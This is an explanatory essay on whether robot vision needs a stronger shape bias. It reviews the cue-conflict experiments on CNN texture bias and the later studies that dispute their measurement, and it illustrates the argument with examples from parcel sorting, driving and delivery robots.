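# Shape Bias and Robustness in Robot Vision, and Where Standard CNN Training Falls Short

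## The argument that robots need vision based on shape

Shape bias is the tendency to identify an object by its shape when its shape and texture suggest different answers. People have a strong shape bias, but convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the image-recognition networks that many robots still use, have a weak one when trained on ordinary photo collections. Some researchers conclude that robots need a stronger shape bias to see reliably, because robots work among surfaces and lighting that don't appear in their training photos.

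Amazon's parcel-sorting arm, Robin, has had the kind of trouble that proponents of shape-based vision have in mind. The arm lifts parcels off a conveyor belt with suction cups and sets each one on a small drive robot. Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it* includes test images from three versions of the arm's vision model. The October 2021 version missed two black packages and a third that was partly hidden. A month later the model found the black packages but still missed a heavily covered one, and by February 2022 it found everything in the scene. A black package has the same corners and folds as a brown one. Robin's usual parcels were brown and white, and during the holidays they were mixed with others that had pictures of cartoon characters or pop singers.

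This case is only suggestive. Amazon Science does not explain the miss, and black packaging also hides the edges and creases that a shape-based system would need. Robin's network was also not a plain CNN, at least by the time Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) described it in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*. Its core was a small vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding small filters over it. To reduce failures, Amazon staff outlined the packages by hand in images where Robin had failed, added those images to the training set and retrained the model. In six months the team halved the number of packages that the system could not pick and cut its perception errors tenfold. Anyone who argues for shape bias has to show that it provides a benefit beyond that of retraining with more data.

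### Convolutional networks and standard training

An image reaches a CNN as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small grid of weights, for example three by three. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it and adds up the products. A high total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, say an edge between dark and light. The network repeats this at every position, so one filter yields a whole map of where its pattern occurs. For a filter w and a greyscale image x, the value of the map at position (i, j) is

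y(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

where a and b run over the rows and columns of the filter. Later layers apply filters of their own to these maps, and with each layer a larger region of the image can affect a single value. The last layer turns the final maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The design leaves room for shape, since the late layers take in much of the image. What the filters pick up depends on the training.

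Standard training fits a CNN's weights to labelled photographs, usually from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images. A competition based on ImageNet set the direction of the field. According to The Register's *Object-recognition AI*, a CNN called AlexNet won it in 2012, and by 2017 most of the CNNs that followed had passed 95% accuracy.

In each training step, the program feeds the network a batch of photographs, randomly cropped and sometimes flipped left to right, compares the network's scores with the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, on their own data set in batches of 256 images. They made 60 passes through the data, with a step size of 0.1 that shrank tenfold after the 20th pass and again after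 the 40th. The network is then tested on photographs from the same collection that were held back from training. On ImageNet, the pretrained ResNet-50 ranks the right class first for 76% of the test images and in its top five for 93%.

Those scores hold for photographs much like the ones the network learned from. Developers still reuse ImageNet networks for quite different tasks to avoid starting with random weights. Robin's vision system also began with pretrained models, which could already detect edges and planes.

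### Shape, texture and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the set of contours that describe its three-dimensional form. These include contours inside the silhouette, such as the line where two faces of a box meet. They define texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, as with fur or brick. The distinction depends on scale. A single bottle has a shape, but a photograph packed with bottles shows a bottle texture, because any one part of it looks much like any other.

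A large picture printed on a parcel is therefore not texture in this sense, since the figure in it has contours of its own. In a well-known case from driving, researchers at the firm Cognata found that camera software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real ones, as MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* reported. The pictures had the shapes of cyclists, so a network that relied more on shape could easily have made the same mistake. Shape bias is a remedy for misleading texture, which accounts for only some of the odd surfaces a robot comes across.

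A distribution shift is a difference between the images a system was trained on and the images it processes in use. New packaging or a warehouse with different lighting causes one. Corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and glare, are a narrower class of shift that degrades the image without changing the scene.

Robustness is how well performance holds under a stated distribution shift, and the shift has to be stated fairly exactly. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) ran YOLOv8, a CNN that locates and labels objects, on images from a research car's cameras. They scored it by mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes and labels match the true ones. YOLOv8 scored 53% in fog on rural roads and 17% in fog on highways. Each score comes from only 30 images, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but "robust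 to fog" would clearly be too loose to describe this detector.

### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Networks trained the standard way decide by texture more than by shape.
2. Where a robot works, surfaces and light change more than shapes do.
3. A robot acts on what it sees, so it needs greater robustness than a photo classifier.
4. A stronger shape bias would supply that robustness.

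Therefore a robot needs vision with a stronger shape bias than standard training provides.

Researchers can test premise 1 without a robot, since it concerns only what a network does with images. Whether premise 2 is true depends on where the robot works. A welding arm in a car factory is set up for parts in fixed positions, so hardly anything changes for it. The premise seems plausible on a street, because a car keeps its shape when it is repainted, when it rains and when it gets dark. It is harder to defend for Robin's conveyor belt, where soft mailers have no fixed shape. Li and colleagues describe piles in which other parcels cover some packages partly or completely. Amazon's engineers also mention crinkled white envelopes lying on other white envelopes, where even a person can't tell where one begins and the other ends. On the belt, the visible contours change at least as much as the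 surfaces do.

An accident in Tallinn in October 2026 illustrates premise 3. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the robot entered the crossing against a red light, a city bus braked sharply and hit it, and up to nine passengers were injured. A photo classifier that misreads a signal only produces a wrong label. The robot's operator, Starship, attributed the misreading to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. Texture played no part in that explanation, so on Starship's account the accident supports premise 3 but not premise 4.

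Some robot errors are less serious. When Robin drops a parcel, it can try again or call a person. But it still needs to be very accurate because of the volume of packages. The fleet handled up to 5 million a day in the period that Li and colleagues studied, and at that rate an accuracy of 99.9% would still leave 5,000 errors daily. Amazon Science reports that the company's researchers don't consider 99.9% good enough.

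The argument depends most on premise 4, which is a causal claim. Suppose a training method makes a network both more shape-biased and more robust. The shape bias may have caused the robustness, or the training may have produced the two separately, in which case an engineer could get the robustness without the shape bias. The robustness in premise 4 also has to cover the changes described in premise 2. A network that handles artificial pixel noise better is not necessarily better at finding black parcels. If premise 4 is false, the other three premises still imply that robots have a serious vision problem, but they give no reason to look for the solution in shape.

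### Where the argument came from

The idea that shape has a special role in vision comes from research on children. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*. They found that young children who had heard a made-up name for an unfamiliar object tended to apply it to other objects of the same shape, rather than to objects of the same size or texture. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes a later experiment in which very young children who learned to attend to shape went on to acquire more nouns than children without that training. Geirhos and colleagues cite the 1988 study for the broader claim that shape is the most important single cue in human object recognition. But the study tested naming, so it is not by itself evidence that a preference for shape helps people see in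 difficult conditions such as rain.

For years many computer scientists assumed that CNNs recognised objects by shape, combining edges into parts and parts into objects. Samuel Ritter and colleagues reported in 2017 that CNNs had a shape bias like that of children, but they had compared shape with colour, not texture. Geirhos and colleagues then made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin, and found that standard CNNs mostly classified them by texture, while people classified them by shape. They also retrained a CNN on images whose textures no longer indicated the class, and reported that it was more robust to most kinds of image distortion.

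Their explanation already contains premises 2 and 4. They wrote that all sorts of noise, including rain and snow, easily distort local textures, while "the object shape remains relatively stable". Robert Geirhos himself told The Register in February 2019 that the weakness of current CNNs in rain and snow was a problem for autonomous cars. He described the benefit more boldly to Quanta Magazine, saying that the shape-based network "got more robust for free".

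Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) open *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* by naming robotics and autonomous driving as safety-critical fields in which robustness matters most. Most of the team worked at the research centre of Bosch, the car-parts maker. They share the worry behind premise 3 but reject premise 4, attributing the gain in robustness to the variety of the training images. Robotics was a reason for both their research and that of Geirhos and colleagues, but neither team used a robot in its experiments. Geirhos and colleagues worked with photographs of everyday objects and animals, and Mummadi and colleagues with 20 classes from ImageNet.

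### The image networks that robots run in 2026

Small onboard computers still usually run a CNN detector, most often from the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which finds and labels all the objects in an image in a single pass. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) calls YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. That is its makers' description, but *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) also reports wide use in autonomous cars, drones, delivery robots and service robots. Standard convolutions run on almost any chip. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) reports real-time lane following and object detection by three recent YOLO versions on a Jetson Nano, a small computer board from Nvidia. Transformer-based detectors have come closer to CNNs in accuracy on standard benchmarks. Gohari and colleagues found that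 the two large transformer models they tested did much better than YOLOv8 in bad weather, but they consider such large models impractical to run live on a vehicle.

Robot arms and humanoids that follow instructions increasingly rely on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam, 2026), though a newer group with under a billion runs on consumer graphics cards. RT-1, a forerunner of these models, processed its camera images with a CNN called EfficientNet-B3 (*A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the ResNet family of CNNs among the common image encoders, the parts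 of a robot model that turn pictures into features. But three prominent vision-language-action models, π0.5, SmolVLA and OpenVLA, use vision transformers as their encoders. π0.5 and SmolVLA use SigLIP, and OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2.

Zeng and She (2026) point out in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* that developers mostly inherited these encoders from earlier vision-language models without publishing tests of the alternatives. When the two swapped encoders, SigLIP gave the smallest errors in SmolVLA. In the larger π0.5, DINOv2 did best on one set of tasks and nearly tied with SigLIP on the other. They measured how closely the predicted movements matched recorded ones, which is weaker evidence than a robot completing its task.

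Geirhos and colleagues made their case about CNNs trained on ImageNet labels, so it applies most directly to the onboard detectors, though even there only loosely. A detector also learns to draw a box around each object, and because the sides of the box follow the object's extent, this training probably encourages the use of outlines more than class labels alone do. The encoders in vision-language-action models differ more from those CNNs in both training and design. SigLIP learned by matching images to captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Only tests on those encoders can show whether they too favour texture.

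## What shape bias is and how it is measured

Most of the evidence for premise 1, the claim that standard networks favour texture, comes from the cue-conflict experiment. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and four CNNs on images whose shape and texture conflicted, and researchers still use the experiment's score to compare networks. Several teams have since argued that the score measures something too narrow to support premise 1, and in 2025 and 2026 three of them each reached a different conclusion about the premise.

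### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tried a simpler approach and removed the texture altogether. They turned photographs of objects into black silhouettes and into line drawings of the edges. CNNs recognised far fewer silhouettes than people did, and they fell even further behind on the line drawings. But these networks had been trained only on photographs, and CNNs tend to do badly on kinds of images missing from their training, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore needed images that looked more like photographs and contained both shape and texture.

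Geirhos et al. (2019) collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, chair and truck. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and for objects such as clocks they showed many of the same object together. They kept only pictures that all four networks they tested classified correctly, since a network can't follow a cue it fails to recognise.

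They then merged the pictures in pairs by style transfer, a technique that itself uses a CNN. A program runs both pictures through the network. From the object picture it keeps the feature maps, the maps that the filters produce. From the texture picture it keeps only a table called a Gram matrix, whose entry for two feature maps Fᵢ and Fⱼ is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p)

where p runs over all positions in the picture. The sum captures how strongly two patterns occur together and discards where they occur. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its maps resemble those of the object picture and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture picture. The cat with elephant skin is one such image.

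The 160 objects and 48 textures can be paired in 7,680 ways. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 combinations of shape category and texture category. They left 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people classified all 1,280 images. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further processing in the brain, because a CNN handles an image in a single pass. Participants then had a second and a half to click one of 16 category icons. The neutral instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories.

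An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks scored below one half, but standard training still produced quite different scores.

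Several checks supported the result. A very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one also favoured texture, as did a ResNet trained on Open Images, a different photo collection. When the researchers told a new group of people to ignore texture, their answers hardly changed. Another group, told to ignore shape and name the texture, still gave many shape answers. But the CNNs favoured texture less when the researchers cut textures out along the silhouettes of objects and placed them on a white background. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret, because a cut-out texture doesn't cleanly separate shape from texture. Later work on backgrounds makes this weaker preference look more important than it did at the time.

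### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

The cue-conflict score measures preference, which is whether a network follows shape or texture when the two disagree. Premise 1 is usually read as a claim about ordinary images, where they agree. For those images, the relevant quantity is reliance, which is how much accuracy a network loses when one kind of information is missing. A third quantity, sensitivity, is how well a network can recognise a class from one cue alone.

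A network's sensitivity to shape, its reliance on shape and its shape bias can differ. A network that recognises a zebra equally well from its stripes or its outline is sensitive to both cues but relies on neither, because either is enough on its own. When shown a teapot with zebra stripes, however, it has to give a single answer. Even a slight preference for stripes may make it answer "zebra" every time, in which case its shape bias on such images will be zero.

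For a robot, preference matters when an object's surface looks like that of another class, and reliance matters when fog or blur removes surface detail. A parcel in unfamiliar wrapping doesn't fit either case neatly, because the new surface usually doesn't belong to any other class the robot knows.

The formula also ignores how often a network picks either the shape class or the texture class. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a network that picks the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that picks the shape class for 80% of images and the texture class for 20% gets the same score, although it recognises one of the two cues in every image and the first network does so in only 10%.

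Something similar happens when developers compress real networks by quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it can run on a small computer, such as the one on board a robot. Kim and colleagues tested ResNets at precisions from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the networks became less accurate on ImageNet and did worse on separate tests of shape and texture. Their cue-conflict score still rose, so a developer who looked only at shape bias would have thought the networks were improving and becoming more like people.

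Even blurring the test images raises the score. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) slightly blurred the input to a large vision transformer trained on captioned images, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80% with a slightly stronger blur. Blurring also lowered the transformer's accuracy from 78% to 72% across 17 tests with altered images.

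Wolff and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2018 experiment, argue that the eye's optics and the first stages of visual processing filter out fine detail, especially in a glimpse as short as a fifth of a second. The blur that made the transformer's errors most like people's closely matches that filter. If they are right, part of the gap between people and CNNs arose because the CNNs received fine texture that the participants could not use.

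Some researchers now word their results accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026) presents a training method that moves a network's cue-conflict answers most of the way towards those of people. It describes this as a shift in preference and does not claim a strict reduction in texture reliance.

### How much the background contributes

Style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, including the originally white background. Cues for the texture class therefore cover far more of the image than they would in a photograph of a cat with real elephant skin.

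*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) tested whether this matters by fading the background of the cue-conflict images to white in six steps, leaving the texture inside the object unchanged. It also replaced classification with a procedure that psychologists use with children. The network processes three images: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. Whichever of the two has internal features closer to the anchor's counts as the network's choice. Guessing would give 50% shape choices.

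With the full background, ResNet-50 chose shape about 2% of the time, even less than in the original experiment. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more than half the time, and the vision transformers did so 70% to 80% of the time. Every network chose shape more often as the background faded, and the pattern was much the same when the researchers went back to ordinary classification.

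Results from this procedure need caution, because even an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights showed a fairly strong shape bias. In these images, the anchor and its shape match had exactly the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels alone could produce a match. However, when Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions, the networks still chose shape more often than chance.

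Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, repeated the background masking on 86 networks, using a version of the score that corrects for accuracy. Masking raised scores consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, it raised them about as much as stylised training raised scores on the original images. Stylised training replaces the textures of the training images with those of paintings.

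So a good part of the measured texture bias comes from the amount of texture in the picture. This weakens the claim that CNNs misclassify objects because of the objects' own surface texture. But a CNN whose output changes with the pattern behind an object still has a weakness, and robots see objects against carpets, gravel and conveyor belts far more often than against plain white.

### Removing one cue at a time

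*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges premise 1 most directly. Besides objecting to the background, it raises two other objections to the original experiment. First, the supposed textures also contained shapes. An image with "clock texture", for example, contains recognisable clock faces. Second, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were small silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

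They replaced the conflict with suppression, which means weakening one kind of information in an ordinary photograph and recording how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories, and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide and break up parts such as an eye or a wheel.
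- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people did the same task, with written category names instead of the icons. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each kept.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
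|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN for mobile devices | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned images | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The most important result is that ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy when small image tiles were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the texture almost intact, so a network that needed only texture should have lost little accuracy. Weakening the texture reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

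They also showed that training has a large effect. The second ResNet-50 in the table has the same architecture as the first, but it was trained with stronger regularisation, more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, and it kept 62% of its accuracy when the small tiles were shuffled. The researchers acknowledge that some modern training methods blank out patches of the image, which resembles shuffling them, so part of the gain may come from familiarity. The result doesn't extend to all small networks. MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet also had up-to-date training but kept less than a quarter of their accuracy.

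The kind of image also matters. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite pictures, weakening the texture hurt performance substantially, while shuffling hurt it less than it had on everyday photographs. Fields and housing estates are largely patterns, so a drone that classifies the ground below it may need texture more than a delivery robot does.

The comparison between 80% and 28% has a weakness, which is that the two cues were not suppressed equally. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived its suppression, with the untouched image as 1. Texture stood at about 0.52 after the bilateral filter, and shape at about 0.18 after the 6 × 6 shuffle. The shuffle therefore removed more than four fifths of the shape, while the filter removed about half of the texture, so the shuffle would be expected to hurt more. Shuffling also creates a false edge at every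 tile border. They mention both the leftover texture and the artificial edges among their limitations.

### Testing each cue separately

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of each of the cue-conflict images. They identified the shape in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. They also agreed with one another less about texture than about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

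A person who can't tell what a texture represents can't choose it, so the high human score of 95.9% partly reflects how hard the textures were to name. Participants kept giving shape answers even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape. The team took this as a sign of how difficult it is to disregard shape, but some of those participants may not have recognised the texture.

The restriction to 16 categories can also credit a network with a shape or texture that it didn't really recognise. If a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit", which isn't among the 16, and its next is "cat", the experiment records "cat". Kim and colleagues calculated the effect for a range of CNNs trained on ImageNet. With the restriction, the networks chose the shape class for 20% of the images on average and the texture class for 30%, which gives a shape bias of 40%. With all 1,000 classes allowed,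 the figures were 4% and 21%, which gives a shape bias of 16%. The restriction makes CNNs look more shape-biased, so correcting it supports premise 1, unlike most of the other corrections. However, with all 1,000 classes allowed, three in four answers matched neither cue.

The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images instead of combining conflicting cues in one. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten, such as hourglass and clock, are easy to recognise by shape, and ten, such as strawberry and cheetah, by texture. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black. For the texture images, a program cuts patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

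The score depends on how high the correct class ranks among all the network's answers. If the correct class for image i has rank rᵢ, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

Kim and colleagues give a network a score of 1 when it ranks the correct answer first, 1/2 when it ranks it second and 1/100 when it ranks it hundredth. They calculate this sensitivity separately for shape and texture, then measure the network's preference by dividing each sensitivity by the sum of the two. For a standard ResNet-50, texture's share was 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49 by this measure, which indicates no texture bias.

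The even split is limited evidence because the test doesn't put shape and texture in conflict. It compares how well a network recognises hourglasses from their contours with how well it recognises strawberries from their surface. Different classes could shift the balance either way, and the researchers chose theirs partly to make the two cues about equally recognisable. On average, the CNNs' first choice was correct for 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes, whereas people did better on the shapes. White lines on black are unfamiliar to networks, so some of that gap may come from the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to abandon line drawings.

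To validate the benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Methods designed to encourage shape produced a statistically significant increase in shape preference on REFINED-BIAS. On the older test, which uses cue-conflict images, some of these methods produced no significant increase, while adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels, produced a sharp one. Kim and colleagues count these results in favour of REFINED-BIAS because adversarial training isn't meant to teach shape. But that reasoning assumes that each method does what its designers intended. If adversarial training does push networks towards shape, the older test measured its effect correctly.

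### Matching the damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues address the uneven suppression in the work of Burgert and colleagues. They argue that accuracy may fall either because the network depends heavily on the cue or because the alteration destroyed a lot of useful information. Measuring how much shape or texture survives doesn't show which explanation is right. For example, shifting a picture of a cat sideways by five pixels sharply lowers measures of edge alignment but leaves the cat just as recognisable.

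The Semantic Degradation Index measures the damage from different alterations on a common scale. It estimates how much each alteration mixes up the categories, without using any of the networks under test.

1. A fixed formula turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its coarse and fine patterns in 21 regions.
2. Standard statistical methods find the combinations of those numbers, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images.
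3. In that space, the researchers compare how far apart the categories lie with how widely the images scatter within each category:

   J = [Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²] / [Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²]

   Here μₖ is the average of the nₖ images in category k, μ is the average of all images, and zᵢ is a single image in category k.
4. They repeat the measurement on the altered images, in the same space, and take

   SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

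An index of 0 means the categories are as distinct as they were before the alteration, and higher values mean they are harder to tell apart. Two alterations with the same index do about the same damage, so any difference in a network's accuracy between them should reflect what the network relies on.

Jiang and colleagues applied this to 800 photographs, selected the same way Burgert and colleagues selected theirs. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps the picture smoothly. They varied the strength of both and compared five CNNs wherever the index values overlapped. At similar values, all five kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. On this evidence, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape after all.

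A likely cause of much of the reversal is Jiang and colleagues' switch from shuffled tiles to warping. Shuffling small tiles cuts an eye or a wheel apart, whereas warping bends it but keeps it in one piece. The matching may not be responsible, because four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur in a pilot Jiang and colleagues ran before they used the index to compare the alterations. With each alteration at one fixed setting, ResNet-50, for instance, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. They had also replaced Burgert and colleagues' filter with blur, but Burgert and colleagues had tried Gaussian blur themselves and found patterns similar to their main results.

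Blur also removes shape information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of losing texture. When Burgert and colleagues compared smoothing methods, Gaussian blur preserved about 66% of the shape information and the bilateral filter about 80%. Some of the accuracy that CNNs lose under blur must therefore come from softened contours. The index also probably makes the unaltered images look better separated than they are, because its space was fitted to the same 800 images that serve as the reference. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, which is somewhat reassuring. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and images they used.

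### Whether networks see the arrangement of parts

People who say they recognise an object by its shape usually mean its overall form. A chair, for example, has a seat on legs with a back above it. None of the scores described so far isolates the use of overall form, because a network could resist a misleading texture by detecting one distinctive detail, such as the curve of an ear.

Doshi and colleagues designed a test in which such details can't help. Each item is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square tiles. The tiles might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both pictures at once from random noise. At every step it computes one correction to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then applies both together. The set contains 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal.

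The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of picture pairs for which a network classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. Ignoring texture doesn't raise the score, because the two pictures in each pair have identical texture.

ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, or 17%. A vision transformer trained on labels in the standard way solved 24%. SigLIP, using a transformer of the same size with about the same ImageNet accuracy, solved 78%, and a DINOv2 model solved 61%. Doshi and colleagues also tested BagNets, which are CNNs limited to patches at most 33 pixels wide. The best BagNet classifies 61% of ImageNet images correctly, but none solved more than 6% of the pairs. So the seams between tiles don't reveal the answer, and a network can do quite well on ImageNet with almost no information about how an object's parts fit together.

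The researchers also traced where the ability comes from by restricting which patches a vision transformer could compare in each layer. The score collapsed when patches in DINOv2's middle layers could draw only on neighbours one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when they could draw only on distant patches.

Raising a network's shape bias barely improves this ability. Stylised training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units each raised the cue-conflict score considerably but the Configural Shape Score slightly or not at all. Across all 86 networks, the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

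An earlier test by Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, supports the same conclusion. They grouped each photograph with two scrambled versions that had the same textures but no coherent form, and checked whether a network's features distinguished the original from the other two. People picked out the original 85.5% of the time, and a standard ResNet-50 did so 69.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had the highest cue-conflict score of the networks they compared, but it picked out the original only 52.6% of the time. Maps of the image regions that most affected its decisions highlighted details such as an owl's eye.

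Both tests use artificial pictures, and the anagrams cover only nine animals in a painted style. Still, both sets of results indicate that a training method can raise shape bias without teaching a network to use overall form, which matters for premise 4.

### What survives of premise 1

For a standard ResNet-50, the network that nearly all of these teams tested, the verdict on premise 1 depends on the measure.

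| Measure | Result for ResNet-50 | Does texture outweigh shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference on the original cue-conflict images (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22% shape | Yes |
| Preference with a white background (Tartaglini and colleagues) | Slightly over 50% shape | No, about even |
| Reliance, damage not matched (Burgert and colleagues) | Keeps 80% with texture weakened, 28% with local shape disrupted | No |
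| Sensitivity to separate cues (Kim and colleagues) | Texture share of 0.49 | No, about even |
| Reliance, damage matched (Jiang and colleagues) | Loses more to blur than to warping | Yes |
| Use of arrangement (Doshi and colleagues) | Solves 17% of pairs | Not tested, but overall form counts for little |

The premise, as Geirhos and colleagues first stated it, is too strong. It holds for images in which a foreign texture fills the whole frame, but robots rarely see such images.

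Nearly all the results fit a weaker claim, that standard CNNs classify images mainly by local detail, including both texture and small pieces of contour, and make little use of an object's overall form. This would explain why Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues seem to contradict each other. Shuffling small tiles and blurring both destroy local detail, and both greatly reduce CNN performance. Shuffling large tiles and smooth warping disturb the overall form but leave most of the detail in place, and they reduce performance less. REFINED-BIAS neither supports nor undermines the weaker claim, because its contour drawings contain small parts as well as whole outlines.

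The weaker premise still gives a robot's designer some reason to worry, since fog, motion blur and distance all remove fine detail. But a remedy would then have to do more than raise the shape-bias score, because a network can score higher by blurring its input or by getting worse at recognizing texture.

Premise 1 also applies to some robots more than others. MobileNetV3, a small CNN that runs on modest hardware, was among the networks most dependent on local detail. SigLIP and DINOv2, the encoders inside several vision-language-action models, did far better than ResNet-50 on the anagrams, and Kim and colleagues also found a clear shape preference in DINOv2. For robots that use those encoders, premise 1 looks doubtful even in its weaker form, although the tests used single objects and encoders that had not yet been trained on robot data. These comparisons don't cover the detectors that most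 small robots run, because every network tested gave one label to a whole image and none had to find objects in a scene.

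## Why standard training rewards texture

Standard training favours whatever patterns help a network predict the labels of the training photographs. If fur identifies a cat more reliably than its outline does, training favours fur. The same applies to any local detail, so this explanation holds regardless of how researchers settle the dispute over measuring texture bias.

### A worked example with two cues

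Suppose a network has to sort images into two equally common classes. In the training images, texture points to the correct class 95% of the time and shape 90% of the time. Given the class, the two cues are independent, so a misleading texture makes a misleading shape neither more nor less likely. The four possible combinations then occur this often:

| | Shape correct | Shape misleading |
|---|---|---|
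| Texture correct | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% |
| Texture misleading | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% |

The cues disagree in 14% of the images, and in those images texture is right about twice as often as shape. The best classifier therefore follows texture whenever they disagree. It is correct on the 85.5% of images where both cues are right and the 9.5% where only texture is right, for an accuracy of 95%. A classifier that always followed shape would be 90% accurate.

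Now suppose a robot works in a place where texture matches the class only half the time, while shape still matches it 90% of the time. A network that follows texture drops to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while one that follows shape still scores 90%.

The best classifier in this example uses shape as well as texture. It weights each cue by the logarithm of the cue's odds of being correct, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for texture and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for shape. The weights add when the cues agree, which makes the classifier more confident. But it follows texture whenever the cues disagree, even though shape has three quarters of texture's weight. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images, such as the zebra-striped teapot, would therefore be zero.

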